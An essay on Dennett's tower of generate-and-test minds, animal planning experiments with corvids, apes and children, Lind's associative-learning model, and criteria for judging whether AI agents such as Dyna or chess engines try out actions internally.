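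Dennett adds that the inner environment need not be a replica. For example, a miniature stove in the head does not have to be hot enough to burn a miniature finger. Craik would have agreed, since his small-scale model only has to work like its target in the relevant respects. But Dennett requires less than Craik did, because his inner environment has to favour the right actions, and he does not say it must do so by predicting their consequences.

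### How much the filter has to do

Dennett counts mammals, birds, reptiles and fish as Popperian because they can all use information from their surroundings to "presort their behavioral options before striking out". This standard is much lower than the pond example might suggest, where the animal seems to have worked out what would happen if it walked across. Dennett suspects that any purely Skinnerian creatures are simple invertebrates.

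Dennett's examples of such filters include a baby's refusal to crawl onto a sheet of glass above a drop, though it has never fallen, and a rat's avoidance of a food after being sick once. He also counts latent learning as a sign that animals try out actions in their heads. But a rat can learn a maze this way without using what it knows to test actions.

Godfrey-Smith replies that if experience only has to filter which actions an animal performs, classical conditioning is enough. An animal that has learned to associate ice with freezing water may shrink from ice as it would from the water. This keeps it off a frozen pond, so it counts as a Popperian creature by this lower standard, even though it has never considered walking across or judged where that would lead.

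This would upset the order of the tower. Earthworms and their relatives can learn by classical conditioning, but the survey that Godfrey-Smith uses lists no worm that learns from the results of its own actions. By the lower standard, these worms could reach the Popperian floor without first reaching the Skinnerian one.

Godfrey-Smith therefore requires a Popperian creature to have something inside it that assesses consequences. Without this, he argues, the process inside the animal no longer takes the form of variation and selection, which was the point of the tower. People meet this higher standard, and he thinks some other mammals and some birds may too, though this is unclear.

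The higher standard fits Dennett's original argument better. In 1975 he compared the inner environment to the tester in computer programs of the time, in which one part proposed solutions and another accepted or rejected them. He also drew on the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's point that such a program works poorly unless the first part already favours plausible solutions. An animal may therefore avoid a foolish action because it tested and rejected it, or because the action never came up. A trout, for example, probably stays in the water without considering leaving it. The lower standard counts both cases as Popperian, although a hypothesis dies in the animal's stead only when the animal has tested the action.

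### Ranking options by how they feel

The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck pointed out that Dennett had said little about how evolution could get from one floor of the tower to the next. Dennett (2018) agrees in *Comment to Clatterbuck*. He calls his four creatures caricatures, closer to the "specs" for a mind than to a description of one, and sketches some creatures between the Skinnerian and the Popperian.

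These creatures rank their options by the immediate feelings each one arouses. If an action has a bad "smell", the creature drops it without further examination. Dennett places the rat that avoids a food after one illness somewhere on this path. The rat's learning serves the same purpose as a Popperian creature's model, but it is easy to fool because it relies on the food's smell. Dennett calls it a "cheap substitute" for a model with more understanding behind it. He thinks people do something similar when they recoil from a hypothesis because it sounds too much like a claim that nature has purposes. Becoming a creative thinker may largely mean withstanding such reactions long enough to test the idea.

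The comment partly concedes Godfrey-Smith's objection, though it does not mention him. The sickened rat, earlier an example of Popperian filtering, now has only a substitute for it. Whether such an intermediate creature tests its options at all depends on what arouses the feeling.

If the sight of ice frightens the animal, this is classical conditioning again. If the thought of walking onto the ice frightens it, the animal rejects a possible action before performing it, so there is selection inside its head. But the fear is then a cached value, a stored evaluation of the action, and the animal has not worked out what the action would lead to. It would still refuse to cross after a week of hard frost, even if it had seen heavier animals walk over safely. An animal that is afraid because it pictures the ice giving way could, after seeing the others cross, picture the ice holding, lose its fear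 and cross too. Only this animal has an assessor of consequences, with the feeling serving as its judgement of the result.

Dennett says that the options arouse these feelings immediately, which fits a cached value best. A creature that compares cached values before it acts is a plausible step towards a Popperian one, because it can already weigh options against each other, though it would still need a model to predict their results. Dennett's comment therefore partly answers Clatterbuck's question about gradual evolution, but it doesn't show that filtering by feeling is enough to make an animal Popperian.

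### From a tower to a network

Godfrey-Smith also adds a floor that Dennett left out, for Humean creatures, which learn by classical conditioning. He names them after the philosopher David Hume, who thought that when ideas occur together, one comes to bring the other to mind.

Three neurons are enough to show how this could work. Neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, but at first only A can make C fire. If the event that activates B regularly accompanies the one that activates A, B will often be active when C fires. Each time this happens, the connection from B to C gets stronger, until B can make C fire by itself. The animal now responds to B's event as it used to respond to A's. It has learned without generate-and-test, because it did not produce a range of responses and discard the bad ones. Godfrey-Smith agrees with Dennett that selection came first, since natural selection built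 the neurons, but the first kind of learning it built was probably not another form of selection.

The evidence for this order comes from a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng. Classical conditioning appears in nearly every group of bilaterally symmetrical animals, and one study reported it in a sea anemone. Reports of learning from the results of actions are patchier, covering bees, crabs and crickets but not spiders or wasps. If the record is complete, all Skinnerian creatures are also Humean, as the lower part of the tower requires. Godfrey-Smith warns that the record may well be incomplete, because failures to find an ability are hard to interpret and publish.

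He thinks the tower probably becomes a network above the Skinnerian floor. Animals can go beyond learning from reward by using abstract concepts, copying others, making maps or reasoning about causes, and they seem able to do some of these things without the others. Bees that have learned to choose the larger of two objects can do so with objects of new sizes. Octopuses return to their dens after long, looping hunting trips, often from a different direction, which may mean they use a map. Stingrays and red-footed tortoises can learn by imitation.

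Imitation doesn't fit easily into Dennett's order, because he put learning from others on the top floor. Godfrey-Smith describes a model by Alan Rogers in which animals that blindly copy their neighbours spread through a population of trial-and-error learners, because they avoid making their own mistakes. Once copiers become common, they do worse, because the environment changes from time to time and few of their neighbours have found out what now works. The copiers don't need to test actions internally. Dennett could fairly answer that Gregorian creatures do more than copy, because they also think with words and other tools. But that answer makes language the top floor and leaves simpler social learning without a place in the tower.

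On this view, there may be several routes to the Popperian creature, and Godfrey-Smith finds the one through causal reasoning the most natural. He calls animals that can reason about causes Pearlian creatures, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. A Humean creature can learn to expect fruit when the wind blows. A Skinnerian creature can learn to shake branches, but only after happening to shake one. A Pearlian creature can work out from the wind's effect that it could get fruit by shaking the branch itself. An animal that tests an action internally also has to work out what the action would do, perhaps without having tried it.

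### Crows, two-year-olds and a falling block

Taylor, Cheke and colleagues (2014), in *Of babies and birds*, tested this ability in New Caledonian crows, which make their own tools in the wild, and in 22 children who had just turned two. They used a clear box with a reward on a platform inside. When a small block fell onto the platform, it turned and released the reward. The crows got meat, and the children got a marble that they could roll down a toy track.

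On some trials the block rested on a ledge inside the box with a second reward attached. The crow or child pulled at this reward, accidentally knocked the block onto the platform, and saw what the block did. On other trials the block lay in front of the box, and the crow or child had to pick it up and put it through the correct one of six holes to get the reward. They had never done this before, and repeating the earlier movement would not help.

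Five crows had 100 trials of each sort, and none ever put the block into the box. Sixteen of the 22 children did. One of them succeeded before seeing the block fall, so Taylor and colleagues excluded that child from further analysis. The other 15 needed about six trials on average, counting both sorts.

The crows were physically able to insert the block. Three others learned to do so, in about 112 trials on average, when the experimenters rewarded them at each stage, first for pushing it off the ledge and then for moving it from places further and further away. The five crows were also interested in the block at first. Within their first ten trials with it outside the box, all five touched it, and three picked it up and dropped it. By the last ten, none went near it, though they still readily collected the meat when the block was on the ledge. The law of effect predicts this, since they repeated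 the movement that had been rewarded and gave up on the one that had not.

The comparison with children is less reliable. The experimenters encouraged the children to get the ball but did not prompt the crows. They also excluded 14 other children because the equipment jammed or the children put their hands into the box. Of the 14 successful children whose behaviour they could analyse in detail, five tried a wrong hole first and may have succeeded by trial and error. The other nine used only the correct hole, far more than chance would predict.

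An earlier experiment by von Bayern and colleagues had suggested that these crows could do better. Crows that had pushed down a platform with their beaks to get food later dropped a stone on the platform when they couldn't reach it. Taylor and colleagues think those crows succeeded because they had felt themselves move the platform, whereas their own crows had only watched the block move it. Jacobs, von Bayern and colleagues (2015), in *Corvids create novel causal interventions after all*, replied that the negative conclusion was premature, citing both the method and the theory behind it. In a review, Taylor (2020) sees growing evidence that New Caledonian crows do not reason about causes they cannot observe. The 2014 experiment tested only five crows with one kind of box, so it could not settle the matter by itself.

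The result is also weaker evidence about Popperian creatures than about Pearlian ones. The crows may not have understood that the block turned the platform, or they may have understood this but never thought of putting the block through a hole. If so, their inner environment had nothing to test. The children who succeeded probably understood what the block did, but they could have acted on the first idea that came to them, without imagining the result of any other.

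## Do corvids and apes plan for the future?

In a planning experiment, the experimenter offers an animal several objects, and the animal only has to choose the one that will be useful later. It does not have to come up with the action itself, as the crows with the falling block did. An animal that chooses well may have imagined using the objects in the later situation, or it may just prefer an object that has brought it food before.

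### The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis and the spoon test

Much of this research responds to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which the psychologists Doris Bischof-Köhler and Norbert Bischof put forward in 1985. It holds that only humans can act for a need they do not currently have. A person can buy bread for tomorrow's breakfast straight after a large dinner, but a full animal should take no interest in food for the morning. Squirrels and jays that hide food for the winter are not clear counterexamples, because they may hide it without thinking of the winter. Young scrub-jays hide all kinds of objects before they begin to retrieve any, and in one experiment, rats kept storing food in places where it repeatedly spoiled or disappeared.

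The hypothesis could be true even if animals test actions in an inner model. For example, a hungry rat that works out which path leads to food is acting for a need it has now.

The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a test of foresight in animals based on an Estonian children's story, which Scarf, Smith and Stuart (2014) retell in *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down*. A girl dreams of a party where the guests get chocolate pudding, but she has no spoon and can only watch the others eat. The next night she goes to bed holding a spoon. An animal passes the spoon test if it picks up the right tool while away from the problem and keeps the tool until it can use it. Tulving thought that only humans could relive the past and imagine themselves in the future, but accepted that an animal passing the test would refute him.

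An animal can pass these tests for simpler reasons than planning. It may have an inborn tendency to store things, or the sight of the apparatus may prompt it to take the tool. It may also learn during the test that taking this object leads to a reward. If it already wants the reward when it chooses, its success does not test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. The hardest possibility to exclude is that training has made the tool attractive in itself, because an animal has to learn what a tool does before it can plan to use it.

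### Apes with hooks and hoses

Mulcahy and Call (2006) reported the first well-known success in *Apes save tools for future use*. According to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*, they trained five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get fruit out of an apparatus. Six of these apes were then shown the baited apparatus but could not reach it, and they could choose from two suitable and six unsuitable tools. The experimenters led them to a waiting room and removed any tools they had left behind. An hour later, the apes returned and were given access to the apparatus. They could get the fruit only if they had taken a suitable tool with them and brought it back.

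On average they did this in 7 of 16 trials, but the orangutan Dokana succeeded in 15 and the bonobo Joey in only 2. Scarf and colleagues estimated that an ape would succeed by luck in about one trial in eight, and three of the six apes did reliably better than that. After a 14-hour wait, Dokana still succeeded in more than half the trials and the bonobo Kuno in 8 of 12. Two bonobos and two orangutans also passed when they could not see the apparatus while choosing.

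As a control, Mulcahy and Call rewarded four other apes for bringing back the tool when there was no apparatus to use it on. These apes did worse, which suggested that the others had not simply associated the tool with food. The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf objected that two of the four never brought the tool back, so they never received the reward that could have taught them to, and that the other two did as well as two of the apes in the first experiment. He added that the same tools were correct on every trial and that the apes presumably wanted grapes the whole time, so the experiment did not require them to foresee a different need.

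Mathias and Helena Osvath reported higher scores in 2008. Two chimpanzees and an orangutan learned to suck fruit soup from an apparatus through a plastic hose. They then chose one of four objects in a room from which they could not see the room with the apparatus. Just over an hour later, they were allowed to go to the apparatus. Each ape had 14 trials, and the three brought the hose with them in 11, 12 and 11 of these. They did about as well when one of the other objects was a grape, which they could have eaten at once.

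Suddendorf, Michael Corballis and Emma Collier-Baker objected that the hose might simply have been the most valuable object on offer. They wanted a test in which the same objects are right on some trials and wrong on others. Osvath answered that they had criticised each experiment separately, although the experiments served as controls for one another. According to Scarf and colleagues, he also argued that a mere association should weaken over the trials, because taking the tool never brings food immediately.

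Scarf and colleagues also think association would produce more uniform results. In a similar test by Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck, seven of ten chimpanzees failed all 17 trials, and in another study six long-tailed macaques failed all of theirs, although monkeys learn associations well. But animals also differ in how readily they carry objects and in what they learned beforehand. Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees had also failed to save tokens they could exchange for food. In *Great apes can defer exchange*, Osvath and Persson (2013) found that chimpanzees and orangutans could do this, but granted that after so much training the apes may have picked the token as a "heavily reinforced stimulus".

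Apes that expected to need a tool might be more careful with it. *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use* points out that the apes in the earlier experiments often lost their tools, and that none of them secured their tools against loss or hid them from competitors. An orangutan that hangs up its tool, as in the title, takes that kind of care, but one animal's habit is weak evidence.

### Jays that stocked the room without breakfast

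Caroline Raby and colleagues tested the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly in 2007, with eight western scrub-jays. *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008) describes cages with three rooms in a row. Each evening the jays ate powdered pine nuts, which they could not store, and then went without food overnight. In the morning, the experimenters put them in one of the end rooms for two hours. The jays always found breakfast in one of these rooms and never in the other. After three mornings in each, they received whole nuts and could store them in either end room. They stored three times as many in the room without breakfast as in the other.

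Raby saw that the jays might have stored food in that room because they had come to associate it with hunger. So in a second experiment, both rooms offered breakfast, peanuts in one and dog food in the other. The jays stored in each room some of the food it usually lacked.

Learned value is a poor explanation for the jays' behaviour, unlike the apes', because the jays had no long history of reward for storing food in the right room. But jays store food by nature, and critics including Suddendorf and Corballis have suggested that any foresight they show may be confined to storing food. An inborn tendency to put each food where the bird has not recently found it would be enough to explain the second result.

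Later work separated present from future wants using specific satiety, the drop in an animal's appetite for a food it has just eaten a lot of. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 review, concludes that Eurasian jays seem able to provide for future needs that conflict with their current wants. This counts against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, but jays could pass such a test using specialised rules for storing food and still be unable to try out other kinds of action in an inner model.

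### Ravens that saved stones and bottle caps

Ravens also store food, but they do not habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, therefore tested five hand-raised ravens on both activities, with four birds in each. The ravens learned to open an apparatus with a stone and to exchange a bottle cap with a person for food. They also learned that certain other objects were useless. They were then shown the apparatus when they had no stone, or the person when they had no cap. An hour later, in another place, they could choose from a tray holding the useful object and three useless ones. After another wait, they could use what they had taken.

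Some versions of the test added a small, immediate food reward to the tray. Counting how often the ravens took the useful object gives these totals:

| Wait before use | Small reward on the tray? | Stone | Bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| Almost none | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

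Kabadayi and Osvath stress that the ravens chose correctly on all eight of their first trials, before they could have learned from the test. They also argue that if the object had only intrinsic value to the ravens, the delay before they could use it should not have affected its appeal, but the ravens gave up the small reward more often when they could use the object straight away.

Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf replied in the same year that simpler explanations were possible, for example, that training had made the stone and the cap valuable in themselves. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, wrote more bluntly that the experiment "does not demonstrate planning in ravens" and called for studies that explicitly test the alternatives. The critics still needed to explain how the stone could become valuable to the ravens when taking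 it brought them no immediate food.

### Lind's model, in which value spreads backwards from food

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, gave such an explanation and simulated both the ape and the raven experiments. His model relies on conditioned reinforcement, in which a stimulus that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding itself. For example, a rabbit that has often heard a click before food will learn to do things that produce only the click.

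The model stores two kinds of value. One, *v*, is the value of performing a behaviour *B* in response to a stimulus *S*. The other, *w*, is the value that the stimulus itself has acquired. When an animal meets *S*, does *B* and then meets a new stimulus *S′*, both change:

Δ*v*(S→B) = α[*u*(S′) + *w*(S′) − *v*(S→B)]

Δ*w*(S) = α[*u*(S′) + *w*(S′) − *w*(S)]

Here *u* is the inborn value of a stimulus, which is high for food and zero for an apparatus, and α is the learning rate. Without *w*, the first rule is the cached-value rule, which failed to explain the rats' behavior in the Y-maze. Adding *w* lets the apparatus first gain value from the food, and taking the stone then gains value from the apparatus.

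In the model, the probability of choosing a behaviour is proportional to exp(β*v*), so a larger β favours the highest-valued behaviour more strongly. Lind set α to 0.2, β to 1, the value of the main reward to 6 and the starting value of every behaviour to 1. The table applies these settings to a raven that takes a stone, reaches the apparatus, uses the stone and eats. In the table, the apparatus starts with no value and, for simplicity, Lind's small costs of acting are left out.

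| Training trials | Value of the apparatus (*w*) | Value of taking the stone (*v*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 4.03 | 1.90 |
| 8 | 4.99 | 3.15 |

On the first trial, taking the stone loses value because the apparatus is not yet worth anything. After that, it gains. Meanwhile, five unrewarded experiences with a useless object reduce the value of taking that object from 1 to 0.33. The chance that the raven picks the stone from among three useless objects is then

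exp(3.15) / [exp(3.15) + 3 exp(0.33)] = 0.85

In the model, the ravens' 35 training trials with the bottle cap raise its value to 5.98 and the chance of choosing it to 99 per cent. The real ravens scored 89 and 99 per cent. A simulated raven with these values would also get all eight first trials right about half the time, so the first trials are weak evidence of foresight. If *w* is removed, the value of taking the stone falls to 0.17 after eight trials, and the simulated raven picks it only 22 per cent of the time, slightly less than chance.

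The model also counters Osvath's argument that an association should weaken. Taking the tool loses some value when nothing follows immediately, but regains it when the animal later uses the tool and gets food. Lind similarly attributes the ravens' perfect scores in the experiment without a delay to the food that quickly followed every correct choice. This explanation seems incomplete, because the ravens already chose perfectly on the first trial, before the quick rewards could have changed any value. However, they had just walked past the apparatus or the person on the way to the tray, which may have reminded them of training, when the reward had also been immediate.

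Other results fit less well. Lind's simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ravens did, perhaps because the real birds had much more experience of objects and experiments. The bottle cap is a more serious problem, because the simulated ravens had so much training with it that they would almost never take the small reward instead. With the values above and a small reward worth 2, a simulated raven should choose the stone 67 per cent of the time and the cap 97 per cent. The real ravens chose them about equally often, 74 and 73 per cent of the time, and took the small reward on the rest of the trials. A harsher penalty for the delay might reduce this gap, but nobody measured how much the ravens valued each reward, so the settings are partly guesswork.

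The simulation also overestimated how often apes in Mulcahy and Call's control would bring back the tool. Lind excludes food-storing because the model has no changing states of need, so it doesn't explain the scrub-jays' food-storing. Like any agent that relies on cached values, the model would also fail a test of outcome devaluation.

Osvath and Kabadayi (2018), in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, defended their conclusion against Redshaw and his co-authors. Lind quotes their definition of flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope", in areas where the animal has no natural predisposition. Lind points out that his simulated animals meet this definition although they cannot simulate an outcome themselves. Because the definition describes what an animal achieves and not how, ravens may plan in Osvath and Kabadayi's sense without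 inner trial.

A 2018 study of children by Dickerson, Ainge and Seed provides some evidence that learned value can produce success on the spoon test. The children saw a problem and later chose between two objects that were both valuable to them, only one of which would solve it. Those under five chose at random, although they could remember the problem. If the only alternatives to the correct object had been useless ones, these children would have looked like planners.

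### Crows that had to choose between useful tools

In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues ran the kind of test that Suddendorf and his co-authors had asked for. The team included believers and sceptics, including Suddendorf and Taylor, and registered its plan in advance. The crows first learned to use a stick to get meat out of a tube, a stone to collapse a platform and a hook to work a food dispenser.

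They then learned a sequence of events with the tube. A crow saw the baited tube for a minute, then moved to the next compartment, where it couldn't see the tube. Five minutes later, it could choose one of five objects: the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or a small piece of apple. Ten minutes after that, the door opened and the crow could return to the tube. On some trials the tube held apple and the tray held meat, so the best choice was to take the meat.

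In the test, the crow instead saw the platform and the dispenser in alternation, for five trials each. It had never gone through the sequence with either. If it had chosen by each tool's value alone, it should have taken the stick, which had brought the most food in the previous stage. Neptune chose the correct tool in 9 of 10 trials, Triton and Uranus in 7 and Saturn in 3. A crow choosing at random among the five objects would be correct in 2 trials on average. The crows may have learned to ignore the ball and the apple, but even a crow choosing at random among the three tools would score 7 or more only about 2 per cent of the time. The crows' scores did not improve significantly during the test.

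The crows provide better evidence of planning than the ravens do, because one fixed value for each tool cannot explain why a crow chooses the stone on one trial and the hook on the next. But the crows had already used the stone at the platform and the hook at the dispenser, so they could have learned to value each tool highly in combination with its own apparatus. A crow that still remembered the platform after five minutes might prefer the stone for that reason, without considering what would happen when the door opened. Lind's published model has no such memory, but adding one would be simpler than adding an ability to simulate.

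Boeckle and colleagues cannot completely rule out some kind of associative learning, though they think the delays make it unlikely. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (2019), Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues had already given crows problems in which they needed one tool to get another, with each stage out of sight of the others. This kind of planning requires remembering a hidden stage, but a memory can also act as a cue for a learned response.

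Corballis and Suddendorf long argued that mental time travel was unique to humans, but Corballis later came to credit other animals with it, according to Scientific American's *A New Frontier in Animal Intelligence*. Suddendorf still holds that scrub-jays lack humans' ability to simulate almost any event and judge how likely and desirable it is.

### Covering both ends of a forked tube

Redshaw and Suddendorf devised a simpler test that requires no tools and no long wait. An experimenter drops a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and it comes out of one of two exits. To be sure of catching it, the animal has to hold a hand under each. An advantage of the design, according to *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare for certain and uncertain future outcomes*, is that a child has no good reason to ignore either outcome, because the two are equally likely and preparing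 for both takes almost no effort.

Four-year-olds cover both exits on the first trial and keep doing so. Two-year-olds rarely do at first, though some learn to. In a 2024 comment, *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, Redshaw and Suddendorf summarise their results with five chimpanzees, five orangutans and four monkeys. Three chimpanzees, one orangutan and one capuchin covered both exits without training, but all five later went back to covering one.

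Success after many trials would not demonstrate foresight. Two hands catch the reward every time and one hand catches it half the time, so an animal that learned only from reward should come to prefer two. This also makes it odd that the five animals stopped using both hands. They may have first done so by accident, or perhaps the additional rewards were not worth the extra effort to them.

Jan Engelmann and colleagues thought that covering two exits was unnatural for chimpanzees, and published an adapted test in 2023. The chimpanzees had two pieces of food to protect from a human competitor. They protected both more often when the human might take either than when it was clear which one was at risk. Redshaw and Suddendorf replied that covering both exits could not be very unnatural if three of their five chimpanzees had done it unprompted. In *Invited Reply* (2024), Engelmann, Völter and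 colleagues agreed with them that no single task can settle whether an animal represents alternative possibilities. A chimpanzee might guard both pieces simply because both seem threatened, without representing two different futures.

Researchers have since given the test to other species. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (2025) reports that elephants tested individually performed much like two-year-old children. It also notes that some individuals in some primate species have learned to cover both exits fairly consistently.

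An animal that fails the forked-tube task may still be able to test actions in an inner model. The task requires it to represent two possible results of someone else's action, whereas a rat at a junction could compare two paths by predicting a single result for each.

### Small samples and missing replications

Most of these conclusions rest on very few animals. The Osvaths tested three apes, Kabadayi and Osvath five ravens, and Raby's team eight jays. Boeckle and colleagues started with nine crows, but three did not learn to use the tools properly and two failed the training sequence, which left four. Ten trials can establish that Neptune did better than chance, but they provide little evidence about New Caledonian crows in general. Three of the four crows succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 20 per cent to nearly 100 among crows that complete the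 training.

Replications could make up for small samples, but there have been few, and some have failed. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* notes that the scrub-jay result did not replicate in Canada jays. The two species may really differ, so this failure does not show that the original result was wrong. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* mentions failed replications of experiments on future needs and objections to how the results were interpreted. In those experiments, squirrel monkeys seemed to anticipate a future need while rats and rhesus macaques did not, which is hard to explain with any simple account of which animals have foresight.

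### A test that would separate simulation from learned value

An animal that solves a problem by simulating it in steps should do better if it has longer to think. Lind, Lönnberg and colleagues (2017), in *Time Does Not Help Orangutans Pongo abelii Solve Physical Problems*, found no such improvement in two orangutans. But extra time doesn't help an animal that has already finished thinking or does not understand the problem, so the method can give clear evidence only when the animal improves.

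A more direct approach is to change the future after the animal has seen it. Boeckle and colleagues suggest showing a crow the baited apparatus and then visibly removing or destroying it before the crow chooses. The stone is now useless and the crow should take the apple. A further version could show the crow the platform and the dispenser together and then remove only the platform. The three mechanisms predict different choices:

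| What the crow sees | One value for each tool | Value of a tool tied to its apparatus | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Stick | Stone | Stone |
| Platform, then its removal | Stick | Stone | Apple |
| Platform and dispenser, then removal of the platform | Stick | Stone or hook | Hook |

The crow might avoid the stone because the platform's removal upset it, much as a rat might avoid a path that leads to an unpleasant block. The experimenter could test this by taking the platform away and then bringing it back. A crow with an aversion should still avoid the stone, while one that looks ahead should take it.

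The crows must also be unable to learn the answer during the test. Lind recommends withholding rewards at that stage, as experimenters do in revaluation tests. Even then, a crow's first choice after a removal is the most informative, so the experiment would need many more than four birds. To test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis as well, the experimenter could let the crow eat meat until it wanted no more, offer the tools, and open the door to the meat only the next morning.

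A crow could pass the test without picturing itself dropping the stone, by combining two stored facts, that the stone works only on the platform and that the platform is gone. But it would still have to leave behind a tool it had been trained to take, because of what taking it would now lead to. No experiment has yet required ravens or crows to do that.

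## Three criteria for crediting an AI agent with inner trial

An experimenter could give a computer program a test much like the crows', taking the platform away before the program chooses a tool, and then read the code to see how it chose. Whether the program had tried anything out would still depend on whose idea of inner trial the experimenter used. Craik, Tolman and Dennett wrote about animals, people and the machines of their own day. None of them set a test for present AI systems, so any criterion attributed to them is a reconstruction.

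Craik's criterion requires the agent to contain a process that works the same way as the part of the world the agent deals with and as the agent's own possible actions. Given a situation and an action, the process reaches a state that corresponds to what the action would cause, and the agent uses this result when it acts.

Craik also names "unique determination" as the main principle of representation, because a symbol or neural pattern that represents two distinct types of thing is liable to mislead. An experimenter can therefore check whether an agent's internal state differs between, for example, an open door and a shut one. If it doesn't, the agent cannot predict what would happen if it tried to walk through.

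Tolman's criterion applies to an agent that has learned to choose well. Away from the point of choice, the agent then finds out that an outcome has changed in value or that a route has closed. It meets the criterion if its first choice afterwards is right, even though it has not been rewarded for choosing that way since the change.

*Dennett's criterion, weak version.* What the agent has picked up about the world rules out some actions before it performs them.

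An agent meets the strong version of Dennett's criterion if it generates candidate actions internally, predicts their results, and then leaves at least one undone because of its predicted result.

The strong version includes the assessor of consequences that Godfrey-Smith says a Popperian creature must have. Tolman's is the only one of the four criteria that an observer can always check from outside.

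### How Dyna rehearses

Dyna, a design for learning agents that the computer scientist Richard Sutton published in 1990, is a hard case for all of these criteria. Five years earlier, in *The Learning of World Models By Connectionist Networks*, Sutton and Pinette (1985) let a small artificial network wander through a simulated maze without reward. Once they introduced a reward, a learner that could draw on the network's knowledge solved the maze much faster than one without the exploration period. They modelled the experiment on the latent-learning studies and credited Tolman, among others, with advocating this kind of learning.

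They also cited Craik and Dennett together for the view that much of thought consists of forming and using internal models. That view fits Craik better than Dennett, who requires only that the inner environment favour the right actions. Their own network would not have fully satisfied Craik, because they chose to model which stimulus follows which, but not the results of the agent's actions.

Tolman's latent learning and the ideas of Craik, Dennett and Donald Campbell also influenced the general account of planning that Sutton later developed with Andrew Barto. But *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton's short summary of the Dyna results, cites none of the four. It draws mainly on dynamic programming, an engineering method for computing the best behaviour from a complete model.

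Dyna-Q, the simpler of the two versions in that paper, repeats this loop:

1. The agent looks up the cached values of the actions open to it and usually takes the highest.
2. It observes the reward and the place where it ends up.
3. It adjusts the cached value of the action it took.
4. It records in its model that this action, in this place, led to that place and that reward.
5. It picks a place and an action from memory, looks up the result in the model, and adjusts the cached value as if it had just acted. It does this several times, then returns to the start of the loop.

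Real and rehearsed experience go through the same rule:

Q(*s*, *a*) := Q(*s*, *a*) + α(*r* + γ*e*(*y*) − Q(*s*, *a*))

Here *s* is the place, *a* the action, *r* the reward and *y* the next place. The term *e*(*y*) is the highest cached value available at *y*, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose a Dyna agent has learned Tolman and Gleitman's fork, with food worth 1 in both boxes, γ at 0.9 and, for simplicity, α at 1. Entering either box has a cached value of 1, and each turn at the fork has a value of 0.9. The experimenter then puts the agent at the door of the dark box, where it enters and gets a shock worth −1. Its value for entering that box falls to −1, but its value for turning left, towards the dark box, is still 0.9. If it went straight back to the fork, it would be equally likely to turn either way.

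But Dyna first rehearses moves in its model, picking each one at random from the four in its memory. If it picks the left turn, the model returns the end of the dark arm, where the best available value is now −1, and the value of turning left drops to −0.9. The chance of making this correction is 25 per cent with one rehearsal and 94 per cent with ten, the number Sutton used in the experiments on changing mazes. After the correction, the agent turns right, without having taken the left turn since the shock.

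Rehearsal also speeds up ordinary learning. Sutton tested an earlier version of Dyna in a maze of 54 squares, with 0, 10 or 100 rehearsals for each real step. With 100, the agent had generally found the shortest route by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, the agent without rehearsal had learned only the last step before the goal, while the one with 100 rehearsals had learned what to do in much of the maze.

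### Five cases

| | Craik | Tolman | Dennett, weak | Dennett, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tide predictor | No: it has no actions to model | No: it makes no choices | No | No |
| Agent with a successor representation | In part: it stores where its habits lead, not where every action would | Passes revaluation at a familiar fork, usually fails a detour | Yes: news of a bad outcome steers it away | Doubtful: it compares outcomes but only looks them up |
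| Chess engine given the rules | Yes: the rules give the result of every legal move | In part: it gets round obstacles on the board but cannot learn that its goal has changed | Yes | Yes: it follows moves through and drops bad ones |
| Network trained on many mazes | Unknown without looking inside | May pass, though perhaps because training rewarded rerouting | Yes, if a remembered block changes its route | Unknown without looking inside |
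| Dyna | Yes: its model gives the result of each action it has tried | Passes if it has rehearsed enough | Yes | Yes while it learns, no at the moment of choice |

The chess engine is the clearest Popperian in the table, but it does only moderately well by Tolman's standard. It generates legal moves, follows them and the possible replies for some distance, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move with the best prospects. Somebody else supplied its model, which Craik's criterion allows. Tolman's criterion, however, requires an agent to learn about a change, and the engine can't do that on its own. If the organisers of a tournament announce that a draw will count as much as a win, a human player can start playing safe at once, but an engine that scores a draw as half a win will keep taking risks until someone edits the setting. Its very next move may then be different, which shows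 that its lookahead works.

Tolman and Honzik could be fairly sure that their rats had not trained in thousands of three-path mazes, but a network may have done so, with a reward each time it took path 3 after meeting a block on the shared stretch. Its choice of path 3 in a new maze would then be a trained response to a familiar kind of cue. For such agents, Tolman's criterion needs a further condition, that training has not already rewarded the right reaction to this kind of change. Testing the network on many different changes would also help. A maze with 20 doors that can each be open or shut has about a million (2²⁰) patterns of blockage. A network that reroutes correctly on a random sample of them, after training on a few hundred, has learned something more general than a list of responses.

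### Trial during learning and trial at the moment of choice

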